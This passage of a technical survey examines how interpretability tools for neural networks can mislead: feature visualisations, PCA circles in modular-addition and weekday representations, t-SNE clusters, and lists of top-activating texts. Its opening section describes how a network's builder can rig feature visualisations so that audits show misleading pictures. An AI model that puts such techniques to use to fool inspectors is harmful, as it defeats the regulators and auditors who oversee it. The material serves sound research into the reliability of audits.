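Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can change its feature visualisations almost at will. The search starts from noise, and its images never look like photographs. They therefore added a small classifier to Inception-V1 that distinguishes the two, so that an altered unit behaves as before on photographs but differently during a search. For example, a unit can respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation shows a doughnut.

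Altering every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent, a difference of about 200 of the 50,000 photographs in the validation set. The correct label was among the network's top five for 88.330 per cent of photographs, down from 88.858 per cent. These small losses come from errors by the added classifier, which was right for 99.49 per cent of held-out images. The altered network gave the same answer as the original for 98.62 per cent of 5,878 photographs of things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes.

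A second method, which needs no classifier, relies on synthetic images producing higher activations than photographs. The researchers added components to a layer of ResNet-50 that stay inactive for photographs but dominate when activations are unusually high. The synthetic images for all 512 units in the layer then looked nearly identical, and accuracy did not change. The method also worked on an adversarially trained network, where the difference in activations is smaller, but accuracy fell slightly, from 63.924 to 63.784 per cent.

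These experiments prove that a unit's picture can be completely unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. They matter most for audits, in which a regulator inspects a network that someone else built. They show that this mismatch is possible in ordinary networks, but not how often it occurs.

An auditor can also look for the extra parts in the altered networks, and for the original units, which remain elsewhere with their usual pictures. Geirhos and colleagues expect that anyone who knows a particular trick could detect it, but that new tricks would follow. Small changes to the search for synthetic images may not defeat a trick. When Geirhos and colleagues turned off the search's random shifts and rotations, the images looked substantially different, but the classifier still recognised them equally well.

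The auditor could also run photographs through the altered unit and see that it responds to feathers and ignores doughnuts. But photographs are not a complete safeguard. Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and others (2024), who changed which photographs activate a unit most without changing its synthetic images.

### Whether the network processes both kinds of image alike

Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch in an ordinary network, Inception-V1, by comparing how it processes photographs and synthetic images of the same class. They used its last-layer units, whose correct interpretations are known because each unit stands for one label. If a synthetic "cat" image shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat.

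They picked ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce in a layer. For each layer, they compared three average correlations: s_same for two photographs of the same class, s_diff for photographs of different classes, and s_syn for a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class. The score is

(s_syn − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

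A score of 1 means a synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do.

The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In most layers, a synthetic cat and a photographed pizza produced activations that were about equally similar to those for a photographed cat. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

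Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain the low scores. The researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains none of ImageNet's classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more alike in nearly all layers than synthetic images and photographs were.

The way the score treats position might explain some of the difference. The correlation uses every activation in a layer, up to 802,816 numbers, and so compares the two images position by position. Photographs of the same class often have a similar layout, with the object in the middle. A synthetic image may repeat a pattern all over, so it could activate the right filters in the wrong places and get a low score. Averaging each filter's activations over all positions before comparing the images would test this.

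Small errors in s_syn also have a large effect on the score in layers where s_same and s_diff are close. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the two differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven layers, but if the difference is 0.02, an error of 0.01 in s_syn still changes the score by 0.5. Low scores across many consecutive layers are more convincing than a low score in any single layer. These scores cover only class units in one network, though, and people mostly want pictures for hidden units, whose role they don't know.

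Passing this test, like passing the randomisation test for saliency maps, would not make a method trustworthy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test, but the viewer would still wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows.

### What the maximum and minimum leave open

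Geirhos and colleagues then asked what anyone could learn from a perfect search. Let f(x) be a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for an image x made up of d numbers that also lie between 0 and 1. A perfect search finds an image x_max with the highest activation, f_max, and an image x_min with the lowest, f_min. A viewer who understands the unit should be able to predict f(x) for other images from these two images and their activations.

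Always answering with the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, requires no understanding, and the error is never more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. According to the theorem, no rule for reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For every rule and every f, there is another function f′ of the same kind, with the same two images and the same two activations, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

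A one-input example shows why. Let both functions be 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, with straight lines between the points given here:

- f₁ is 0.01 at x = 0.5, so it stays low and then rises steeply.
- f₂ is 0.99 at x = 0.5, so it rises steeply and then stays high.

The search returns the same result for both functions. At x = 0.5 they differ by 0.98, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. Making the flat parts flatter can bring this error as close to half the range as desired. The viewer also cannot tell whether f(0.5) is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. Both functions consist of straight pieces and never decrease, and a ReLU network can compute either exactly.

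The table shows whether the pictures guarantee a good prediction when the viewer knows more about the function. "No" means they do not guarantee one for every function of that kind.

| What the viewer knows about f | Can the viewer predict f(x), at least roughly? | Can the viewer tell whether f(x) is nearer to f_max or f_min? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
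| It is a network with the lowest possible expected loss for some data | No | No |
| Its slope is at most L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never decreases, or never increases | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

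For convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between any two of their points, the error is guaranteed to be at least a quarter of the range instead of half.

Maximally activating images fail to identify linear functions for a different reason. The image that maximizes a linear function sets every input to its upper or lower limit, so it shows whether each weight is positive or negative but not how large it is. For example, with two inputs between 0 and 1, the functions 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01 and 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99 both have their maximum at (1, 0) and their minimum at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first is 0.99 and the second is 0.01.

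Limiting the length of the image vector, instead of each number separately, can fix this problem, because the image that maximizes a linear function then points in the direction of its weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that such a constraint could make linear functions predictable. Constraints that researchers add to improve an image's appearance can therefore also make it more informative, provided the viewer knows exactly what they are.

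#### A limit on the slope

Let x_max be the image that maximizes a unit's activation f, which ranges from 0 to 1. If changing every pixel value by at most ε changes f by at most Lε, a viewer who knows L can predict that f stays above one half for every image whose pixel values all differ from those of x_max by less than 1/(2L).

For an undefended network this range is small. If an adversarial change of 8/255 per pixel can lower an activation by 0.5, L is at least 16, and the guarantee covers only images within about 8 of 255 brightness levels of x_max at every pixel. Hardly any photograph is that close to a synthetic image, so the viewer has to predict the unit's response to photographs from their resemblance to the picture, which the slope limit does not cover.

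### How strict the standard is

The theorem requires a prediction to be good for every possible image, and most possible images look like television static. People who study image classifiers are usually interested in photographs. A rule for interpreting the synthetic images could work for every photograph even if it fails for some static.

The theorem also covers any function that a network could compute, whether or not training would produce it. The proof for the table's row on networks with the lowest possible loss only needs some dataset for which f is the best answer, even though the row seems to address training. Geirhos and colleagues choose uniformly random images and give each a random label, with f(x) as the probability that the label is 1, which is very different from training on photographs. They argue that their counterexamples are so simple that ordinary training could easily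 learn them, but they leave open how often it does.

Geirhos and colleagues say that their proof also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, because two functions can agree on the top five or ten photographs and differ everywhere else. Since the proof rules out a guarantee for both photographs and synthetic images, it can't explain why photographs worked better in the experiments with people.

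In the same experiments, participants who saw synthetic images did much better than chance, which seems to contradict the theorem. Geirhos and colleagues reply that for every function a reader interprets correctly, there is another that the same reader would get wrong. This is correct, but it treats all functions as equally relevant. The 82 per cent accuracy is evidence that people's usual way of reading these images works for most of the trained units in the experiment, at least for photographs with extreme activations. Someone looking at a new unit's image still cannot tell from the image alone whether that unit is an exception.

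### Pictures combined with other evidence

In a poster on their work, Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They also advise combining it with examples from the dataset and running their similarity test on any new method.

Olah and colleagues made a similar recommendation when they described the method, writing that feature visualisation alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and treating it as one building block among several. For example, the synthetic images for the unit that responds to fur suggested a hypothesis that differed from the first impression, and the photographs could have refuted it. Photographs also show what activates a unit moderately, while synthetic images normally show only the extremes.

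Even an accurate description of a unit does not show how the network uses that unit. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives this as the reason to combine feature visualisation with other techniques. Pictures had suggested that units in the middle of GoogLeNet detect buttons, patches of cloth and buildings, but had not shown how those units affect the network's decisions.

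The weights between units can supply part of the answer. As *Visualizing Weights* explains, the weights from one channel to a channel in the next layer form a small grid, with one number for each relative position. The grid is hard to interpret without knowing what the two channels respond to, and feature visualisations can provide provisional labels. If one channel seems to detect windows and the next one cars, positive weights in the lower half of the grid would suggest that windows below the centre excite the car channel, and negative weights there would suggest that they inhibit it. A wrong label would make the explanation wrong, so the labels need testing first.

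Units also act together, so an activation atlas shows common combinations of activations instead of one unit at a time. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* builds its examples from a million ImageNet photographs and warns that an atlas depends on the images that go into it. One atlas helps to explain why adding a picture of a baseball can change a network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". Anyone can check this surprising claim by adding baseballs to whale photographs and counting how many labels change.

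## Circles and clusters in plots of hidden activations

A projection shows a whole hidden layer, with one point for each input. If the points form a circle or clusters, that does not establish that the network computes with them. The projection may have created the shape, or the shape may exist in the activations without doing what it seems to do.

The most common projection is principal component analysis. As Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, the first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A plot of the first two components keeps as much of the variation as a two-dimensional projection can.

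### Numbers on a circle

Modular addition starts again from zero when the sum reaches a fixed number p, as the hours do on a clock. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 6 = 4, because 11 − 7 = 4. A network that learns this task represents each number from 0 to p − 1 by an embedding, which is a list of adjustable values. These values start out random, so nothing in them indicates that 5 comes between 4 and 6. After training, a principal component plot often shows the embeddings on a circle.

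A circle suits modular addition because angles also wrap around. Suppose the network places the number a at the angle wa, with coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number. Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of their modular sum. The frequency k is the number of times the points go round the circle as a goes from 0 to p. If k = 17 and p = 59, consecutive numbers are 17 places apart, but the 59 points are still evenly spaced around the circle.

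Networks usually learn several frequencies. Over all p numbers, the sine and cosine of one frequency have equal variance and are uncorrelated with each other and with the waves of other frequencies. Each frequency therefore gets its own pair of principal components, and a plot of that pair is a circle. If two frequencies are equally strong, principal component analysis can mix them and distort the circles.

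Not every network trained on modular addition forms a circle, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) classed only 34 per cent of its one-layer networks as circular, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others had embeddings on lines or more complicated curves. The test for circularity requires the first four components to be almost pure waves, so it may have rejected some networks in which the analysis had mixed two circles.

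### Evidence from ablations

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network adds. It was a small transformer, the design behind most language models. In a transformer, an attention layer moves information between positions in the input by taking weighted averages, and the weights themselves depend on the input. The network learned addition with p = 113 from 30 per cent of all pairs and then got nearly all the others right. According to Nanda and colleagues, it works as follows:

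1. The embedding turns a and b into sines and cosines at a few frequencies.
2. The middle layers combine them using the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa·cos wb − sin wa·sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa·cos wb + cos wa·sin wb.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos w(a + b − c) at each frequency and adds up the results to get the score for c.

At the correct answer every cosine equals 1. At the wrong answers, the waves of different frequencies mostly cancel.

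Nanda and colleagues checked this with measurements that do not depend on a plot. The embedding had substantial strength at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used 5 of them. A weighted sum of cos w(a + b − c) over these 5 frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores. When they replaced the scores with this sum, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores that the sum leaves out did not improve the network's predictions.

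The network was also tested by ablation, which means removing part of a computation to see what changes. Deleting any of the 5 frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. In the last hidden layer, 10 directions carry the sines and cosines of the 5 frequencies. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

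These results show that the network's answers depend on the 5 frequencies, but they are weaker evidence about where the network multiplies the waves. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 hidden units closely match formulas containing products such as cos wa·cos wb. However, because a ReLU is nonlinear, it produces such products even when its input is only the sum cos wa + cos wb.

### Two procedures with the same circle

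Zhong and colleagues compared two networks trained with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention gives every position the same weight, so it can add embeddings but not multiply them. Both networks had nearly perfect circles in their embeddings. The researchers concluded that the network with ordinary attention uses the procedure above, which they call the clock, and that the other uses a different one, the pizza.

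The sum 5 + 6 with p = 7 and k = 1 shows the difference. Neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 6 at 308.6.

The clock adds the two angles. The total is 565.7 degrees, or 205.7 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 4. The score for each answer is the cosine of its angular distance from 205.7 degrees. The score is 1 for 4, 0.62 for 3 and 5, and negative for the rest.

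The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the points for 5 and 6, (0.20, −0.88), which lies at 282.9 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 4 lie on one line through the centre, but some are on opposite sides, such as the midpoint for 1 + 3 at 102.9 degrees. Doubling the angle brings both midpoints to 205.7 degrees. A ReLU network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 5 + 6, this gives a horizontal coordinate of |0.20| − |−0.88| = −0.68, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives a vertical coordinate of −0.28. The result is at 202.7 degrees, closer to 4 than to any other answer. The scores are 0.73 for 4, 0.49 for 3 and 0.43 for 5.

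Apart from the approximation, the pizza's score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c),

which is the clock's score times the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 0 + 4, whose points are nearly opposite each other, this distance is only 0.22, and the correct answer's lead over the next best shrinks from 0.38 to 0.08. Several circles together can make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one may be close on another.

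When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the pizza network's embeddings, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it got every pair wrong at certain values of a − b. With three circles, it reached 91.4 per cent. The clock network reached 100 per cent with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

With one circle left, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the pizza network's scores. The clock formula still explained 75 per cent, so a fairly good fit is not enough to show which procedure a network uses. In theory, the clock formula can explain at most 81 per cent of the variance in a pure pizza's scores, because the extra factor in the pizza formula has a mean of 2/π and a mean square of ½, and (2/π)²/½ = 0.81. Nanda and colleagues measured 95 per cent in their network, which is evidence that it is not a pure pizza.

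### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to tell the procedures apart automatically. Let Q_abc be the network's score for the answer c to a + b, and let E_a and E_b be the embeddings. Gradient symmetricity is

average over (a, b, c) of cos∠(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b),

where ∠ is the angle between the two gradients. A pizza uses only the sum E_a + E_b, so the gradients are equal and the measure is 1. In a clock, the effect of changing a depends on b, so they generally differ.

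Distance irrelevance compares how much the score for the correct answer varies among pairs with the same difference and among all pairs:

(average over d of the standard deviation among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation among all pairs).

A low value means most of the variation depends on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as typical for a pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a clock.

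| Measure | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The clock network's 33 per cent is higher than the formula gives. For a perfect clock with one circle, the cosine between the gradients is cos w(a − b), which averages about zero over all pairs. Zhong and colleagues used only 100 random triples, but the sampling error of about 7 points is too small to explain the gap. The network with ordinary attention may therefore compute its output partly by simple addition.

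Distance irrelevance also fails for a perfect clock, which gives every correct answer the same score and so makes the measure 0/0. For a nearly perfect clock, it describes only the small fluctuations that remain in those scores, and if they happen to depend on a − b, the clock looks like a pizza by this measure.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that blended constant attention with ordinary attention. They found a fairly sharp change from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention increased. They suggest that networks near this change may use some circles for the pizza algorithm and others for the clock algorithm.

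### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that both designs implement the same algorithm. They start from the finding that a first-layer hidden unit typically receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′) before its ReLU. If φ = φ′, this equals

(cos wa + cos wb)·cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)·sin φ,

so the unit depends on a and b only through the sum of their points on the circle, as in a pizza.

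Researchers downloaded a pizza network and a clock network from Zhong and colleagues and plotted the inputs to the hidden units at one frequency. Both plots show a filled disc, with two components accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variance. If attention had already added the angles, the points would lie on a circle. In hundreds of further networks of both designs, the units usually responded most strongly when a and b were close together, as they do when φ and φ′ are equal.

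Their tables only partly support their conclusion that the two designs are very close under all measures. Every comparison between the designs is statistically significant, and they label the difference in gradient symmetricity "very strong". They found that some units in networks with ordinary attention receive an extra term that depends on a and b jointly, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. This fits the intermediate symmetricity of Zhong and colleagues' clock network.

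*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds a more abstract pattern shared by a pizza network and a clock network. Units with the same frequency narrow the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. For frequency 15 and p = 59, this is about every fourth number. Several frequencies together leave one answer. This is similar to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which states that a number's remainders after division by several suitable divisors identify it within a certain range.

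Whether the two procedures count as versions of one algorithm therefore depends partly on the level of description. An experiment could still settle whether a network with ordinary attention needs attention to do the multiplying. It would fix a trained network's attention weights at their averages over all inputs, so that attention can only add. If attention does the multiplying, accuracy should drop sharply. If the ReLU layer does it, most answers should stay correct, and the errors should be concentrated on pairs that are nearly opposite on the circles. Some loss of accuracy is likely in either case, because the network was not trained with fixed weights. A more precise test would let the attention weights vary as usual and remove only the products of waves in a and b from attention's output.

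### Weekdays and months in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found similar circles in models trained on ordinary text. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary vectors, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the principal components. The weekdays and the months appeared in order around circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

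The order is unlikely to be an accident. There are 360 ways to order seven days around a ring, ignoring direction, and only one matches the calendar. For twelve months, there are about 20 million.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether each plot just combined two separate one-dimensional features. They measured how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other, and took the minimum over all rotations of the axes. This minimum is zero for two independent features but above zero for a ring. They also searched for a rotation that puts many of the points in a narrow band, as happens when two features never occur together. By both tests, the weekday plot was less separable than typical ones.

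Weekday activations can form a circle in a plot even if the model doesn't use the circle to calculate anything. Suppose the similarity of two weekdays' activations depends only on how many days apart they are, and decreases with that distance. The first two principal components are then a sine and a cosine, and the plot is a regular heptagon. A model could meet this condition just by learning that neighbouring days occur in similar texts.

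#### Whether the model uses the circle

Researchers can test whether a model uses a circle by changing the activations while the model runs and seeing whether its answer changes. Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B this way on tasks that add days to a weekday or months to a month. They concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

However, an intervention that moves the activation from Monday's place on the circle to Tuesday's should change the answer whether the model adds by rotating or only reads the day from the circle and adds in some other way.

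*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for the second explanation in the related model Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum and then converts 14 to February. The months form a circle at the position of the month's name. At the end of the question, where the model produces its answer, the sum is complete by layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears reliably only at layers 22 to 25.

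They then copied part of the model's activations from one question into another:

- Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months at layer 18 made the model answer February. Such swaps worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without interference.
- Copying from a month question into an addition made the model output the ordinary sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, if answers that were too large by exactly 100 also count. It never output a month.
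- "Three months after June" and "fifteen months after June" are both September, but copying from them produced different numbers, 9 and 21.

The last result is strong evidence against rotation, because rotating by twelve months returns to the starting point, which would make the two questions indistinguishable. The model does use circles to compute the sum, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than months. Feucht and colleagues steered the model's answers by changing the activations' position on these circles, but they had to scale the change up tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the activations also matter.

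#### The gaps between the days

A drawn ring also suggests that the points between two days mean something. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days, so the arcs between the days are interpolated rather than measured. When they moved an early layer's activation along the curve, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states.

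Engels and colleagues reported that an early time of day shifts the activation towards the previous day and a late one towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the ring changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

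Points from ordinary text seemed to fill the gaps between days. In 32,799 excerpts that end in a weekday, the points for each day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their centre, and the centres of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Gupta and colleagues then substituted each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters. The rest of the excerpt had shifted the activations for all seven days together, and in the plain projection this shift looked like movement between days.

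Weekdays are a favourable case for this result because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. The step-like pattern also weakened, but did not disappear, when they excluded weekday names from the model's output.

### Smooth curves from random data

Principal components can turn data without any pattern into a smooth curve. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) gives a formula for a random walk, a path in which every step goes in a random direction. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* shows that after t of n steps, the position along the k-th component is approximately

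√(2λ_k/n) · cos(πkt/n),

where λ_k measures how much the walk varies along that component. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the first two components is a parabola, an arch that seems to have a beginning, a turning point and an end. Other pairs of components give more complicated loops. These plots can mislead even when the components explain a high share of the variance. For a long random walk, λ_k falls in proportion to 1/k², so the first two components account for about 76 per cent of the variance.

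The curve appears because points that are close in time are also close in space, and slow waves describe such data efficiently. In 2023, Shinn described a similar effect for some smooth signals. In a commentary on that work, Dyer and Kording warn that simple, intuitive patterns can mislead because the method optimises a particular statistical property of the data.

Smoothness does not explain the circles in modular addition, because the embeddings start out random and in no order, and a frequency such as 17 puts consecutive numbers far apart. Smoothness is more likely to produce a curve when the data have a natural sequence, such as the years of a century or the stages of training. Plotting a random walk of the same length next to the data shows how much of a curve might come from smoothness alone.

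### Clusters in t-SNE maps

To look for clusters, researchers often use t-SNE, which tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it on the page. For points x_i in the original space, it defines

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖²/2σ_i²),

which is large if x_j is one of the points closest to x_i. Averaging p(j|i) and p(i|j) and dividing by the number of points gives p_ij. For the positions y_i on the page, the corresponding q_ij is proportional to 1/(1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²), and all the q_ij add up to 1. The program moves the points on the page to minimise

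Σ p_ij log(p_ij/q_ij).

This penalises a map heavily for separating close neighbours and only lightly for putting distant points together, so distances between clusters on the page mean little.

The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours the method considers for each point, and the program chooses each σ_i to match. At a perplexity of 5, the map preserves very small neighbourhoods, and chance clumps in shapeless data can look like clusters. At a high perplexity, small clusters can merge into larger ones. A cluster that appears at only one perplexity is weak evidence of a real group in the data.

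Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters. But t-SNE can also produce clusters that are not in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which the map has two obvious clusters although all the distances in the data are nearly equal. In another example, a single badly placed point turns two clear clusters into one blob.

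Nearly equal distances can produce clusters because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves p(j|i) unchanged. It multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same group and 9 between points in different groups. Adding 1,000 changes these to 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances are 31.64 and 31.76. The map stays the same even though the distances within and between groups are now nearly equal.

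This can happen in practice when every point differs from all the others in its own independent way, as with noise in many dimensions, because all the squared distances then grow by about the same amount. The map correctly shows two groups, and it may be useful because it leaves out the noise. But it exaggerates the gap between them, since a point's neighbours in the other group are only 0.4 per cent farther away than those in its own.

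#### Maps that helped

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016) show in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* that such maps can nevertheless be useful. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units on handwritten digits and used t-SNE to map the last hidden layer's activations for 2,000 test images. To measure how well the map separated the digits, they used the neighbourhood hit, which is the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map that belong to the same class as the point. This measure resembles the test of DeepView's layout.

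The researchers expected the hidden-layer map of the untrained network to separate the digits much less well than a map of the raw images. The neighbourhood hit was 83.78 per cent for the untrained network and 89.12 per cent for the raw images, while ten equally common digits mixed at random would give about 10 per cent. Most of the separation in the untrained network's map was therefore already in the images. The clusters were much more distinct after training, but without the map of the untrained network, a reader might have credited all of the separation to training.

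Some points in the trained network's map lay among digits of another class. Rauber and colleagues found that many of these outliers were images the network had misclassified, such as a 3 that it had labelled a 5. The network classified 98.52 per cent of test images correctly, so a sample of 2,000 contains about 30 errors, few enough to examine one by one. The map's distances need not be accurate for this purpose, because a reader can confirm each error by checking the network's output. On photographs of house numbers, the maps also showed interpretable clusters of images and groups of units that seemed to help distinguish the same classes.

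The neighbourhood hit is computed from positions in the plot, so t-SNE can inflate it by pulling groups apart. Computing it from the six nearest neighbours in the 1,000-dimensional layer instead would remove t-SNE's influence from the comparison between the trained and untrained networks.

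## Lists of the texts that most activate a language-model feature

A scatter plot shows a whole hidden layer but not what any one of its units responds to. Researchers usually find that out for a language model by running a large collection of text through it and reading a list of the passages that activate the unit most. These lists serve the same purpose as synthetic images and photographs do for image classifiers.

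A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each unit has one activation per token. The display lists perhaps ten or twenty passages with the highest activations and shades every token by its activation to show which words activate the unit. A histogram beside the list shows how often each level of activation occurs. The reader looks for something the passages have in common and uses it to label the unit, for example as "song titles".

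### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often have no clear label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A layer may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of separate network with which Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays, tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activation vector x of a layer as

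x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x)·d_i,

where b is a constant vector, each d_i is a direction of length one, and f_i(x) is a number that is never negative. Each i is called a feature, and f_i(x) is its activation. There can be far more features than neurons, but only a few are active for any one token. The autoencoder's first layer, the encoder, computes the activations as f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c). Its second layer, the decoder, holds the directions. Training minimises the average of

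‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x),

where x̂ is the rewritten vector. The second term pushes most activations to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

Nobody can read lists for 131,072 features, so researchers often have a language model read them and write the labels.

### One neuron, three subjects

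A label can depend on which collection of text the researcher searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model, with four collections: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other items from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from novels. They represented each sentence by the 768 activations that BERT's last layer computes for a marker at the start of the sentence.

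The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list suggests a clear but different label for the neuron.

To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in each list of ten sentences. Some lists contained random sentences, and others contained the sentences that most activated a single neuron or a random direction, meaning a random weighted combination of all 768 neurons. The annotators knew which collection a list came from, but not whether its sentences were random.

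| The ten sentences | Lists | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the sentences that most activate a neuron are real, since lists of random sentences seldom contain any. But the sentences that most activate a random direction contain patterns just as often, so a clear pattern is no evidence that the network uses that particular neuron to represent something.

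Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. It is unclear how many neurons this average covers, because the table's counts for the separate collections add up to only 25. But neuron 221 alone shows that a clear label can fail to fit other text.

#### Why each collection has its own pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activations. The four collections occupy different regions of the 768-dimensional space, and a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its activations. Within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together.

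The strongest sentences for a direction v are those with the largest v·x. They lie at the outer edge of the collection's region, on the side v points to. Sentences that are close together there share a subject, but a different collection has a different subject at its edge, so the shared subject need not be what v means. Similarly, "north" doesn't mean mountains or heat, although Italy's northernmost towns are in the Alps and Australia's are in the tropics.

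To test this, they compared the distances among a direction's strongest sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). The difference is as predicted, but both values are low, so they give only limited support to the conclusion that the patterns come primarily from local neighbourhoods.

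Unusual sentences also recur in many lists. One Quora question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most distant 1 per cent of questions took up 48 per cent of all places in the lists. The illusion persisted without these outliers.

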